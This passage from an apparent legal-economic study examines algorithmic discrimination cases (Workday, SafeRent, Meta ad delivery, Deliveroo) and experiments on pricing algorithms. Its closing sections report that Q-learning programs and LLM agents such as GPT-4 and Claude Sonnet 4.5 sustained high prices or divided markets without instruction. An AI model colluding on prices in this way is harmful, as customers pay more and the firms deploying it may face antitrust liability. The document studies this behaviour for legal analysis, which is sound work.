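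Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery do not include it. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years might help to identify older applicants. A program could use graduation years to disadvantage those applicants, and the same data may therefore be needed to measure whether it did. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Tenant scores and insurance claims

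Plaintiffs can also bring disparate impact claims over scoring software outside employment. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher that would have paid much of her rent, but a landlord turned her away because of her score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, she and other plaintiffs alleged that the score disproportionately hurt Black and Hispanic applicants because it gave too much weight to credit history and ignored vouchers.

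A federal judge let disparate impact claims against SafeRent proceed in 2023, rejecting the company's argument that it was not responsible because landlords made the decisions. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to stop scoring applicants with vouchers for five years unless independent experts had validated the score. A less discriminatory alternative was unusually easy to identify because the score was meant to predict unpaid rent but did not count vouchers, which are a guaranteed source of rent.

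In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black customers alleged that automated fraud screening led the insurer to examine Black homeowners' insurance claims more closely. They relied on a survey of about 800 policyholders in the Midwest, which found that Black customers were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. In 2023 a federal court in Illinois dismissed some of their legal claims but allowed a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act to go forward.

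The survey is better evidence of a disparity than one person's experience, but it does not show that an algorithm caused the disparity. Employees may have asked for the paperwork on their own, or the groups may have made different kinds of claims. The court accepted the connection as plausible before anyone had examined the software.

### The federal retreat

The EEOC (2024) filed a brief supporting Mobley before the July ruling. The brief cited guidance on AI and disparate impact that the agency has since deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop giving priority to disparate impact enforcement and declared a policy of eliminating such liability "in all contexts". That September the EEOC told its staff to close workers' complaints based only on disparate impact,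 the Associated Press reported. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds. The Education Department and the FTC also moved away from disparate impact months later.

The retreat affects some laws much more than others. Workers can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, and the Supreme Court has held that the housing and age discrimination statutes allow them too. But in 2001 the Court held that private plaintiffs cannot bring these claims under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds. An agency that drops its own disparate impact rule under Title VI therefore removes the main way to challenge unintended discrimination.

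Chang argues that the EEOC's change of position does not undermine the theory that Workday is an agent, because Lin relied on the statutes' wording and ordinary agency law. States can also keep their own rules. California's October 2025 regulations count as an agent anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions through an automated system. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has discriminatory effects and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. In his order, Trump told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws, so these laws may face challenges.

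Opponents of disparate-impact liability argue that unequal results often have causes outside an employer's control, such as differences in schooling. Like the FTC, they object that it pushes companies to choose people by race. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' exam because too few Black candidates would have been promoted, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

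Supporters answer that an intent test misses hidden motives and unnecessary barriers that nobody meant to create. The argument is stronger for learning programs, which can disadvantage a group without anyone having a motive to hide. The defences also let a company keep a tool with unequal results if it is useful enough and no good alternative exists, so a company can avoid liability without equal numbers.

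The objection about choosing people by race still has some force, because a company that picks a version of its software for having a smaller racial gap is taking race into account. But the Court in *Ricci* distinguished between discarding a test's results after people had taken it and designing a fair test beforehand. If a vendor compares versions before scoring any applicants and then applies one version to everyone, its conduct is closer to what the Court approved.

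Even before the order, the EEOC had never sued an employer over its use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Its withdrawal still matters because applicants seldom learn that software scored them, but the agency can demand a company's records during an investigation. Mobley's lawyers have spent nearly four years on the case and, by Workday's account, still have no data on applicants' ages.

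## Meta's job adverts and Deliveroo's rider ranking: judging the criterion instead of the motive

An Italian court and the Dutch and French equality bodies have each found that a company's algorithm discriminated, without asking whether anyone intended it to. In the suit against Workday, the plaintiffs lost their claim about intent but kept one about effects. European law depends less on the distinction between intent and effects. Even direct discrimination, its nearest equivalent to disparate treatment, doesn't require a bad motive, so a court can focus on the criterion a company used and the people it harmed.

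The decisions concern Meta's system for choosing who sees an advert on Facebook, and a ranking that the food-delivery company Deliveroo once used for its riders. The Italian judge ruled on evidence, including testimony. The Dutch and French bodies are not courts; they investigate complaints but cannot enforce their findings themselves. In the US, one case against Meta ended in a settlement and another has survived a motion to dismiss.

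### How Meta chooses who sees an advert

An employer who advertises on Facebook supplies the text and an image, sets a budget and chooses an audience, such as all adults in North Carolina. The budget rarely covers everyone in that audience. Whenever someone in it opens Facebook, Meta runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The highest bid doesn't always win, because Meta also considers how likely people are to respond to the advert and how interesting this person will find it.

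Suppose a garage will pay $2 for each click on an advert for mechanics, and Meta's software predicts that 1.2% of men and 0.8% of women who see it will click. Showing the advert is worth 2.4 cents to Meta if the user is a man and 1.6 cents if she is a woman. If a shoe shop offers 2 cents to reach any user, every man sees the garage's advert and every woman sees the shoe shop's, even though women would have made 40% of the clicks on the job if everyone had seen it. Real auctions use predictions about individuals and give less extreme results, but they can turn a modest difference in predicted interest into a much larger difference in who sees a job.

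Nobody in this example wanted to exclude women. The garage chose an audience of both sexes, and Meta's engineers asked for clicks.

### The audits

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested whether this happened on Facebook itself. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of adverts, including adverts for eleven kinds of job that linked to real vacancies. Each job advert had five versions, one with nobody pictured and the others showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. All ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy.

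The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. The adverts ran at the same time and competed for the same people, so competition from other advertisers can't explain these differences.

Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people they reach, so the researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list it. They built an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from the places where Facebook reported showing the adverts. About 10% of the views came from outside those areas, and the researchers couldn't classify them.

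The researchers also tested whether the gaps arose only because men and women had clicked on different adverts. They made pictures that would stereotypically interest one sex 98% transparent, so that a person saw a white square but software could still read the image. When they targeted all US users, the invisible "masculine" pictures still reached a clearly more male audience than the invisible "feminine" ones. Because users couldn't see the pictures, this is strong evidence that Facebook's software was classifying them and predicting who would like them.

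An advert's budget also affected who saw it. When the researchers ran identical adverts with different budgets, the audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at high ones, probably because other advertisers were bidding more for women's attention. An employer could therefore reach proportionally fewer women just by spending less.

The audit is good evidence of what Facebook did with these adverts in 2019. It can't establish how often real employers' adverts had the same problem, which user data the predictions relied on, or what anyone at the company intended. More recently, the campaign group Global Witness ran tests in six countries, including the Netherlands, France and India. Facebook showed the group's adverts for mechanics mostly to men and its adverts for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA.

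### The US housing case and the redesign

In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with "encouraging, enabling, and causing" violations of the Fair Housing Act. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system created discrimination. Ali and colleagues published their results soon afterwards. By then, Facebook had agreed in settlements of other lawsuits to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or postcode. This prevented advertisers from deliberately excluding women, but the auction could still leave women out.

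The Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over its housing adverts in June 2022 and settled the same day. It alleged disparate treatment, claiming that Meta had deliberately designed algorithms that relied on traits such as race and sex, and also disparate impact, which doesn't require intent. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on either theory. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to change how it delivered housing adverts, under court oversight until June 2026.

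The new system compares the people who see an advert with the people who were eligible to see it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* gives the formula for what the settlement calls variance. For sex it is:

variance = ½ × (|eligible share of men − actual share of men| + |eligible share of women − actual share of women|)

If half the eligible users are women but they receive only 30% of the views, the variance is half the sum of the 20-point gap for women and the 20-point gap for men, or 20%. Meta had to keep the variance below 10% for sex in 91.7% of housing adverts with more than 1,000 views, and for race in 81% of them. If the eligible audience had been half female, the supermarket adverts of 2019 would have had a variance of 35%.

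Meta monitors each advert as it runs and adjusts the bidding. If men are seeing too much of an advert, the software slows delivery to men, speeds up delivery to women, or both. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* points out that the software is designed not to use sex or race explicitly when it bids, but that if it works, the result is much the same as if it used them.

The target counts views rather than people, so ten views by one woman count as much as one view each by ten women. Meta could also meet it by taking views away from men without giving women any more. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system on real adverts and found that it reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. Still, an outsider can check whether Meta meets the target without knowing what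 its engineers were thinking, much as RealPage's monitor can check which data the company's software uses.

### College adverts in Washington

The settlement did not cover adverts for education. In February 2025 a civil rights group, the Equal Rights Center, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., alleging racial discrimination in access to higher education. The *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta disproportionately shows for-profit colleges' adverts to Black users and public colleges' adverts to white users. For-profit colleges often leave their students, especially Black students, with high debts and lower salaries, according to the group's newsletter, *Behind the Scenes*.

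Meta argued that the group had not stated a valid claim under local law. It also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what others publish on them. Judge Yvonne Williams rejected both arguments in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* in July 2025. She called the allegations "archetypal" discrimination claims, according to Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*.

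According to the Washington Lawyers' Committee, which represents the group, the claims rely on D.C.'s consumer protection law and its Human Rights Act. The Human Rights Act also covers practices with a discriminatory effect, so the group can win without proving that anyone at Meta meant to steer students by race. Williams was ruling on allegations and ordered no change to the system.

The Section 230 argument is weaker against a claim about an advert's delivery than it would be against one about its content, because a college writes its own advert but Meta picks the people who see it. Ali and colleagues suggested in 2019 that their results might make it harder for platforms to present themselves as neutral publishers.

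### The Dutch and French decisions

In the Netherlands and France, campaigners used Global Witness's tests to bring complaints about job adverts. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact, so the complainants did not have to prove intent.

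Meta failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. Under EU law, once a complainant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the other side, which helps people who can see a program's results but not its workings. CNN's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* reported that, according to the institute, Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent the stereotyping and must now revise the algorithm. On this reasoning, a company that builds a system to maximise clicks must also check who is missing out.

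France's Defender of Rights reached the same result on 10 October 2025, after a complaint by Global Witness and two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. The Defender gave Meta three months to outline corrective measures, according to Kumararajah's *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*. Meta rejected the decision, Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

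HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports that the French decision finds Meta's system treats users differently "because of their gender" and calls this indirect discrimination. The wording is slightly odd, since treating people differently because of their sex sounds more like direct discrimination, which a company can hardly ever justify.

### Deliveroo: every late cancellation looks the same

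Deliveroo's Italian riders could book their work sessions a week ahead. Every Monday, the 15% with the best statistics got access to the calendar at 11:00. The next 25% got access at 15:00, and everyone else at 17:00, when most sessions were already taken. One rider testified that he could book as many as 40 hours in the earliest group, 13 to 17 in the middle one, and one or two in the last.

The statistics measured reliability and participation. A rider's reliability score fell if they booked a session but did not log in from inside the delivery zone within 15 minutes of its start. Their participation score depended on how often they were available during the busiest hours, 8 to 10 pm from Friday to Sunday.

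Three trade unions sued, arguing that the ranking punished riders who went on strike. Judge Chiara Zompì agreed in the Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* of 31 December 2020. Deliveroo had told her that riders could cancel up to the last minute without hurting their statistics. But its website warned that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice could lower them, and its witness conceded that this was possible. Zompì also held it against Deliveroo that the company never explained how the program calculated the scores, since nobody else could.

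Suppose three riders in the earliest group each book Friday from 8 to 10 pm, then cancel at 6 pm that day. Anna has been offered a concert ticket, Bruno has a fever and Carla is on strike. The program records three cancellations with two hours' notice. If they lose their place in the earliest group as a result, each goes from about 40 hours of work a week to about 15, by the rider's estimate. Bruno and Carla have reasons that the law protects, but the program has no way to record those reasons.

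Carla could not easily have avoided the penalty. If she had cancelled a day earlier, Deliveroo could have given her session to somebody else, and the strike would have achieved nothing. Deliveroo suggested that riders could log in and then refuse every order, but Carla would have had to travel to the delivery zone first, and Zompì thought turning up for work was incompatible with striking.

### Responsibility for what a program ignores

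Deliveroo acknowledged that its platform did not record why riders missed sessions and that the company did not want to know. Zompì located the discrimination in this "blindness", as the unions called it, even though a program that can't identify strikers can't single them out. The program treated people in different situations the same way, so those absent for a protected reason lost future work.

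Two exceptions influenced Zompì. If an accident kept a rider from working consecutive shifts, or if the app crashed, Deliveroo used a program that simulated attendance and preserved the rider's statistics. Deliveroo could therefore take reasons for absence into account, and had decided which ones counted. In Zompì's image, the platform could take off its blindfold whenever it wanted. *Counterfactual fairness*, a study of the ranking, also emphasises that the court saw the blindness as a deliberate design choice and not a technical limitation.

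Deliveroo chose this design, but not necessarily to hurt strikers. The unions alleged that the company had introduced the ranking just as riders began to organise strikes in 2017 and 2018. That timing would have been important evidence in a case about intent, but Zompì did not have to decide what it meant, because discrimination under Italian law does not depend on the employer's intentions. Deliveroo's exceptions proved only that it could have designed the ranking differently, while Coscia's cancellation triggers had helped to prove his intent.

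Zompì's reasoning could apply to almost any attendance rule, since most treat some different situations alike. A company can still justify its rule by showing that it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. Deliveroo relied mainly on its claim that riders were self-employed, which Zompì considered too abstract. The company might have done better to argue that customers need riders to turn up, and that asking for reasons would mean collecting data on illness and union activity. But Zompì objected that riders had no opportunity to excuse an absence by proving a protected reason; she did not require Deliveroo to question everyone.

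Deliveroo had already abandoned the ranking by the time of the ruling. Zompì ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000, publish the decision on its website and pay for an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. She reached her findings in a summary procedure, which is less thorough than a full trial.

### A swimming pool in Eastleigh

Zompì classified Deliveroo's conduct as indirect discrimination. The classic British case on where direct discrimination begins is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people of pensionable age swim free. Women then reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so when Mr and Mrs James went swimming at 61, she got in free and he paid 75p.

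The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men. The Court of Appeal ruled in its favour because its reason for charging Mr James was not his sex. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reversed the decision by three votes to two. The majority asked whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex. He would have swum free if he had been a woman, so the council had directly discriminated. XpertHR's *Sex discrimination* summarises the ruling as holding that the council's intention, motive, reason and purpose were all irrelevant.

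One argument for the rule is that a test of motive would excuse too much. In a case the year before, Birmingham had provided 540 grammar school places for boys and 360 for girls. The Lords ruled against the city even though it had not set out to disadvantage girls. If motive mattered, an employer who turned women away could defend itself by saying it was only trying to please its customers.

British courts keep the rule narrow by requiring an "exact correspondence" between the criterion and the protected trait. Everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the trait, but it need not disadvantage everyone who has the trait. Eastleigh's policy met this test because, among people of the same age, it disadvantaged only men. Those aged 60 to 64 had to pay, while women of that age did not. The Massachusetts preference for veterans in *Feeney* would fail the test because it also disadvantaged men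 who had never served. It would be indirect discrimination, which the state could try to justify.

The EU's Court of Justice asks whether a criterion is "inextricably linked" to a protected trait, which can be a slightly looser test. It has held that an employer who bans all visible signs of belief does not directly discriminate, but one who bans only large, conspicuous signs may, because some religions require head coverings. Such a ban could also affect somebody wearing a large political badge, so the criterion doesn't correspond exactly to the protected trait.

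### When an algorithm could meet the test

Lawyers usually treat algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue that this is legally mistaken and undesirable, because some algorithms in common use may discriminate directly. If direct discrimination doesn't require a motive, a program can discriminate directly even though it has no motive and its engineers had good ones.

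The three developed a test together with the computer scientist Hilde Weerts. As Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, describe it, a claimant has to establish two things:

- Proxy capacity: the program contains a criterion, or a combination of criteria, that is inextricably linked to the protected trait.
- Proxy use: that criterion significantly influenced the result and led to worse treatment. It need not have been the main cause.

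A hiring program that marks down graduates of women's colleges would probably qualify. Many women never attended such a college, but practically everyone marked down for attending one is a woman, just as everyone who lost out at the Eastleigh pool was a man. The test doesn't require anyone to have chosen the criterion, so it could also cover a program like the experimental recruiting tool Amazon scrapped, which had reportedly learned to do this from past CVs.

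Inputs that look harmless separately can also combine into a forbidden one. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year, so everyone over 50 who attended it is a man. Attending the school and being over 50 are each weak indicators of a person's sex, but a program that rewards the combination rewards only men.

Such links are easy to miss. Weerts and colleagues examined a US census dataset, often used by researchers to test programs, that covers 48,842 people. The association between sex and a person's relationship to the householder was 0.271 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable). Yet almost everyone listed as a husband was male, and almost everyone listed as a wife was female. A developer who checked only the overall figure might leave in a category that reveals sex almost perfectly.

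Statistics alone are not enough. The data listed everyone from Laos as Asian or Pacific Islander but included only 23 such people, and the Court of Justice has held that country of birth does not establish ethnic origin. A claimant also needs a plausible explanation of why the criterion would not have applied to them if they had lacked the trait.

Whether Meta's job adverts discriminate directly or indirectly depends largely on the software's inputs. If the software uses a woman's sex to predict that she won't click on an advert for mechanics, and this significantly lowers her chance of seeing it, she has a good argument for direct discrimination. If it uses only the pages she reads, a man who reads the same pages would miss the advert too, and her claim would normally be for indirect discrimination. The audits recorded who saw the adverts, so they can't show which inputs the software used.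 The Deliveroo case is clearer because Anna lost her place along with Carla, so the criterion did not correspond to striking.

### Objections

One objection is that direct discrimination is supposed to be about the decision-maker's reasons, and this approach ignores them. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose that a person discriminates directly when they treat someone adversely and regard that person's protected trait as a factor in favour of doing so. An engineer who asks only for accurate predictions doesn't regard anyone's sex that way, and Eastleigh's council arguably didn't either. Their account fits the ordinary sense of "discrimination" better, but it would make direct discrimination by learning programs very hard to prove, and it is hard to reconcile with *James*.

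*Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination* argues that some conventional distinctions between direct and indirect discrimination don't seem to apply to algorithms at all. The distinctions developed around people, who can usually say which rule they followed, but a trained program may weigh thousands of inputs without following anything a judge would recognise as a rule.

The "but for" question can also be too broad. In one British case, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that he would not have dismissed her if she had been a man, but she lost because the reason was the break-up, and her sex was only part of the background. When a person made the decision, judges can usually tell a reason from a background fact. With a program, they would have to rely on experts who change one input at a time and observe the score, and it is unclear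 how large a change in the score would count as significant.

Weerts and colleagues accept that their test covers only the clearest cases. Most proxies that programs learn, such as postcodes, are only statistically linked to a protected trait and would still be treated as indirect discrimination. It is also unsettled how complicated a combination of inputs a court would accept as a single criterion.

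Whether discrimination is labelled direct or indirect matters because it affects what a company can say in its defence. In *Test-Achats*, the Court of Justice ruled out the use of sex in setting insurance premiums even though sex helps to predict claims. For indirect discrimination, some scholars expect companies to win routinely by showing that their program predicts better than any person could. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, replies that courts need not accept this defence, because the measure of success may itself be biased, as Barocas and Selbst warned. Judges could ask an employer to explain why speaking slowly or playing a certain sport makes someone better at the job, and could insist on a less biased program where an equally accurate one is reasonably available. If they did, claimants would lose less when a court calls the discrimination indirect.

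## Programs that learn to keep prices high: what the experiments show

Zompì could rule against Deliveroo's ranking without finding that anyone meant to hurt strikers, but a plaintiff in a US price-fixing case must show an agreement. That is hardest in a case like the kettle shop's, where the owner asks the program only for profit and the program learns that rivals follow its price rises.

No court appears to have ruled on a case in which separate programs learned on their own to keep prices high. The landlords and casino-hotels allegedly pooled private data through a shared program, and the FTC alleges that Amazon designed Nessie to raise other shops' prices. If programs did learn this on their own, the main evidence would probably be the prices, the instructions people gave the programs and tests of how the programs behave. Economists have run such tests in simulated markets for years but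 disagree about what the results mean.

### A program that learns by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used a method called Q-learning. In the main experiment there were two of them, each choosing from 15 prices and remembering only what both had charged in the previous period. That makes 225 possible situations. Each program kept a table with a score for every price in every situation, estimating the profit it could expect, now and later, from charging that price. After each period it updated one score:

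new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this period + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α is the weight given to new experience (0.15 in the main experiment), and δ is the value of next period's profit relative to this period's (0.95). The programs began by choosing prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest score.

To illustrate with invented scores, suppose both programs charged $1.80 last period, and one of them has a score of 600 for staying at $1.80 and the same score for cutting to $1.60. If it stays, it earns $33 and reaches a situation whose best score is 620, so the score for staying rises to 603.3. If it cuts, it earns $36, but the rival usually responds with a low price, so the next situation's best score is only 560 and the score for cutting falls to 595.2. The program is now less likely to repeat the cut, even though cutting earned more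 that day.

### The market and the profit index

The two simulated firms sell similar products that cost $1 to make, and customers can also buy nothing. Firm A's share of the customers depends on both prices:

A's share = e^((2 − A's price)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − A's price)/0.25) + e^((2 − B's price)/0.25) + 1]

For 100 potential customers, the formula gives these results:

| A's price | B's price | A sells | A's profit | B's profit |
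|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.473 | $1.473 | 47.1 | $22.30 | $22.30 |
| $1.925 | $1.925 | 36.5 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| $1.700 | $1.925 | 58.6 | $40.99 | $22.02 |

The first row shows the competitive outcome, in which neither firm could earn more that period by changing only its own price. The second shows what a monopolist who owned both firms would charge. Calvano and colleagues measured where the programs ended up between the two:

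profit index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0% under competition and 100% under monopoly. If each firm earned $32, the index would be 9.70 ÷ 11.45, or about 85%, the programs' average in the main experiment. When Calvano and colleagues varied the learning settings, the index stayed between 70% and 90%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

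The programs learned very slowly. With one typical combination of settings, they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle into stable behavior, which would take almost a century at one price change an hour. They started raising prices much earlier, but a real shop could hardly afford so much random pricing.

### Forcing one program to cut its price

A firm can gain about $7 in a single period by undercutting a rival that charges the monopoly price, as the last row of the table shows. To find out why the programs didn't do this, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, forced one program to cut its price for one period, and then let both set prices as they had learned to.

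When one program was forced to cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. When both programs had been charging $1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about $1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut first ended up worse off, typically losing 3% to 4% of its long-run profit.

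Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding those who keep to them and punishing those who don't. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned such a scheme, partly because programs with no memory, which could not respond to a rival's cut, charged prices close to the competitive level, as did programs that gave little weight to future profits. Also, after a small forced cut, both programs set even lower prices before raising them again. If they had only been drifting back to their usual prices, one would expect them to raise prices straight away.

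### The same response to a price rise

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and got the same response to a forced price cut. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price, much as it did after a forced cut. Epivent and Lambin had already reported this pattern. A cartel has little reason to punish a member for charging more, although in theory a punishment scheme can react to any departure from the usual prices.

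The return to earlier prices may have a simpler explanation. Once a pair of programs stops learning, its tables determine what happens next in each of the 225 situations, so a researcher can trace every path to its end. In 89% of pairs, all 225 paths led to the same prices or the same repeating cycle. Such a pair will return to its usual prices after any disturbance, whether or not one program undercut the other. Calvano and colleagues had noticed something similar and taken it as a sign that the programs reliably restart cooperation. But even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though more slowly.

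Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also checked whether undercutting would have been profitable. The forced one-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as in the original study. However, a program doesn't have to return to its old pricing after a single cut. Against a rival whose table stayed fixed, the best possible plan would have increased a program's profit by 17.5% on average, but the programs had stopped experimenting before they found it.

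The last test paired each program with a partner from a different run, with learning switched off. Average prices fell from 67% to 13% on an index that also runs from competition to monopoly. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop when they swapped partners, though profits partly recovered with further learning. If a program had learned a general policy of punishing rivals, that policy should have worked at least partly on a new rival.

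The rival's response does make a brief price cut unprofitable, so these results don't show that the response is harmless. The main experiment also trained the programs for a fixed two million periods. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead trained five pairs by the original rule, the best plan gained only 10.4%, though five pairs are too few to show how general that is. Even so, forcing a price cut is not enough on its own to establish that a program punishes undercutting.

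An expert witness who tested only one company's program against a new rival might see nearly competitive prices, even if the program had kept prices high for years against the rival it learned with. The court would therefore need both companies' programs as they were at the time of the high prices, and companies that keep retraining their software may not have saved old versions.

### High prices without threats

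Other researchers had already questioned the link between high prices and threats. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, den Boer and colleagues showed that programs can produce a price drop and recovery without responding optimally or following a punishment scheme. To rule this out, an expert would have to check every possible departure from the usual prices, which den Boer and colleagues managed only for a market with two prices.

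Abada and Lambin attributed high prices to the way programs explore. Suppose a program tries a price cut while its rival happens to be experimenting with an even lower price. The cut earns little, so the program gives it a lower score and seldom tries it again. If the same thing happens to the rival, prices can stay high because both programs underestimate what a price cut would earn. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) sets out mathematical conditions under which Q-learning firms keep prices high without punishing or rewarding each other, and other conditions under which they do punish.

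Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can stay high even when the firms' programs contain no threats and neither firm is making a mistake, in the sense that neither could do better by switching to a different program.

Whether pricing programs keep prices high depends heavily on how they learn. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learning methods in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, prices were near the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings that didn't involve a method called UCB. When two UCB programs met, prices stayed close to the maximum. The study didn't test Q-learning, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence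 that firms commonly use it to set prices. A court therefore can't assume that a defendant's software behaves like the Q-learning programs Calvano and colleagues studied.

These findings weaken the inference from high prices to purpose. Prices may be high because a program learned to punish rivals for undercutting it, because it learned badly, or because two methods that are harmless on their own interact to raise them. If the program learned badly, it makes little sense to say that it was aiming at high prices, since it could have earned more by cutting them. Even if experts prove that a program punishes rivals, that does not show what its owner wanted.

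Customers pay too much in all these situations, so some researchers would disregard purpose. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) discusses a check that regulators could run on a seller's pricing data. The check would detect programs that make statistical mistakes as well as those that learn to collude.

### Petrol stations and simulated traders

Evidence from real markets is scarcer, partly because firms seldom disclose what software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after the stations adopted algorithmic pricing (cited in Lee and Park, 2026, *Faithful yet Collusive*). Margins rose only at stations that had competitors, and where two stations competed, only if both had adopted it. This suggests that margins rose because competition weakened, since better forecasting should also help a station with no rivals or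 one whose rival still sets prices by hand.

However, Assad and colleagues had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software, and they couldn't examine the programs. The programs may have learned to keep prices high, or they may have followed rules that somebody wrote for that purpose. Margins would look much the same either way, but the difference matters a great deal in a case about intent.

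*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites a study by Adams and colleagues in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. It also reports that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found similar behaviour in simulated financial markets, where traders using Q-learning could sustain higher profits than competition would normally allow. Gary Gensler, then the head of the SEC, raised the same concern about real markets. Spoofing law would fit this conduct poorly, because traders can compete less aggressively with one another without placing any orders they mean to cancel.

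### Language models as price-setters

A language model such as GPT-4 has already been trained on a vast amount of text, so a shop can use it without first going through years of random prices. It also takes instructions in plain English, which a court can read. Fish and colleagues put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, for 300 periods at a time. Each agent saw its own sales and profits and both firms' recent prices, and it could write notes for its next turn. The agents could not send each other messages, and nobody told them that the rival was a computer.

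Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, the written instructions given to a model. Both made the firm's long-run profit the agent's top priority. The first added that the agent should not "undermine profitability". The second instead encouraged the agent to try risky or aggressive options and included a reminder that a firm usually sells more when it charges less than a competitor. Neither prompt mentioned cooperating with the rival or avoiding price wars.

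Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts. With the first, they were much higher, and profits came close to the monopoly level. With the second, the average price was about $1.69 and the average profit $28.62, for a profit index of about 55%. The second prompt's reminder that a lower price sells more added no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first prompt whether a lower price would sell more, the answer was yes all 20 times, so the change in emphasis was apparently enough to change the prices.

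The average price barely moved when Fish and colleagues rewrote the second prompt to say that early profits were better than late ones, although in theory firms that care less about the future find it harder to sustain high prices. In February 2026 they tried the first prompt again with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The average profit was $27.19, which gives an index of (27.19 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29), or 43%.

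The agents also adjusted to each other's prices, but only slightly. A ten-cent difference in the rival's price was associated with a difference of about one cent in the agent's next price under the first prompt, and about a fifth of a cent under the second. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with rewards and punishments, but it is equally consistent with a seller loosely following its rivals' prices, as the petrol station owner does when the station across the road changes its price.

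### Other models and other set-ups

Language models from more than one company have kept prices high, and models have also limited competition in ways other than pricing. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which language models chose how much of several products to sell and divided the markets between them without being told to. Lee and Park tested nine models in the pricing market. With two firms, the profit index was 98% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for GPT-5. With three firms, the figures were 36% and 27%. Most of the smaller open models priced so low that they earned less than they would have under normal competition. The three-firm figures are averages of only six runs per model, and results varied widely between runs.

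How a firm connects the model to its market can matter as much as the prompt. Bichler and colleagues found that models kept prices high when they saw the full record of rivals' prices and chose a new price every period. When models instead received a summary every 25 periods and chose how often to charge each of several prices, prices fell towards the competitive level. They avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, and warn that auditors who examine only the prompt and the model could miss the cause of high prices. A plaintiff would therefore want to know what information the firm gave its model, how often, and why.

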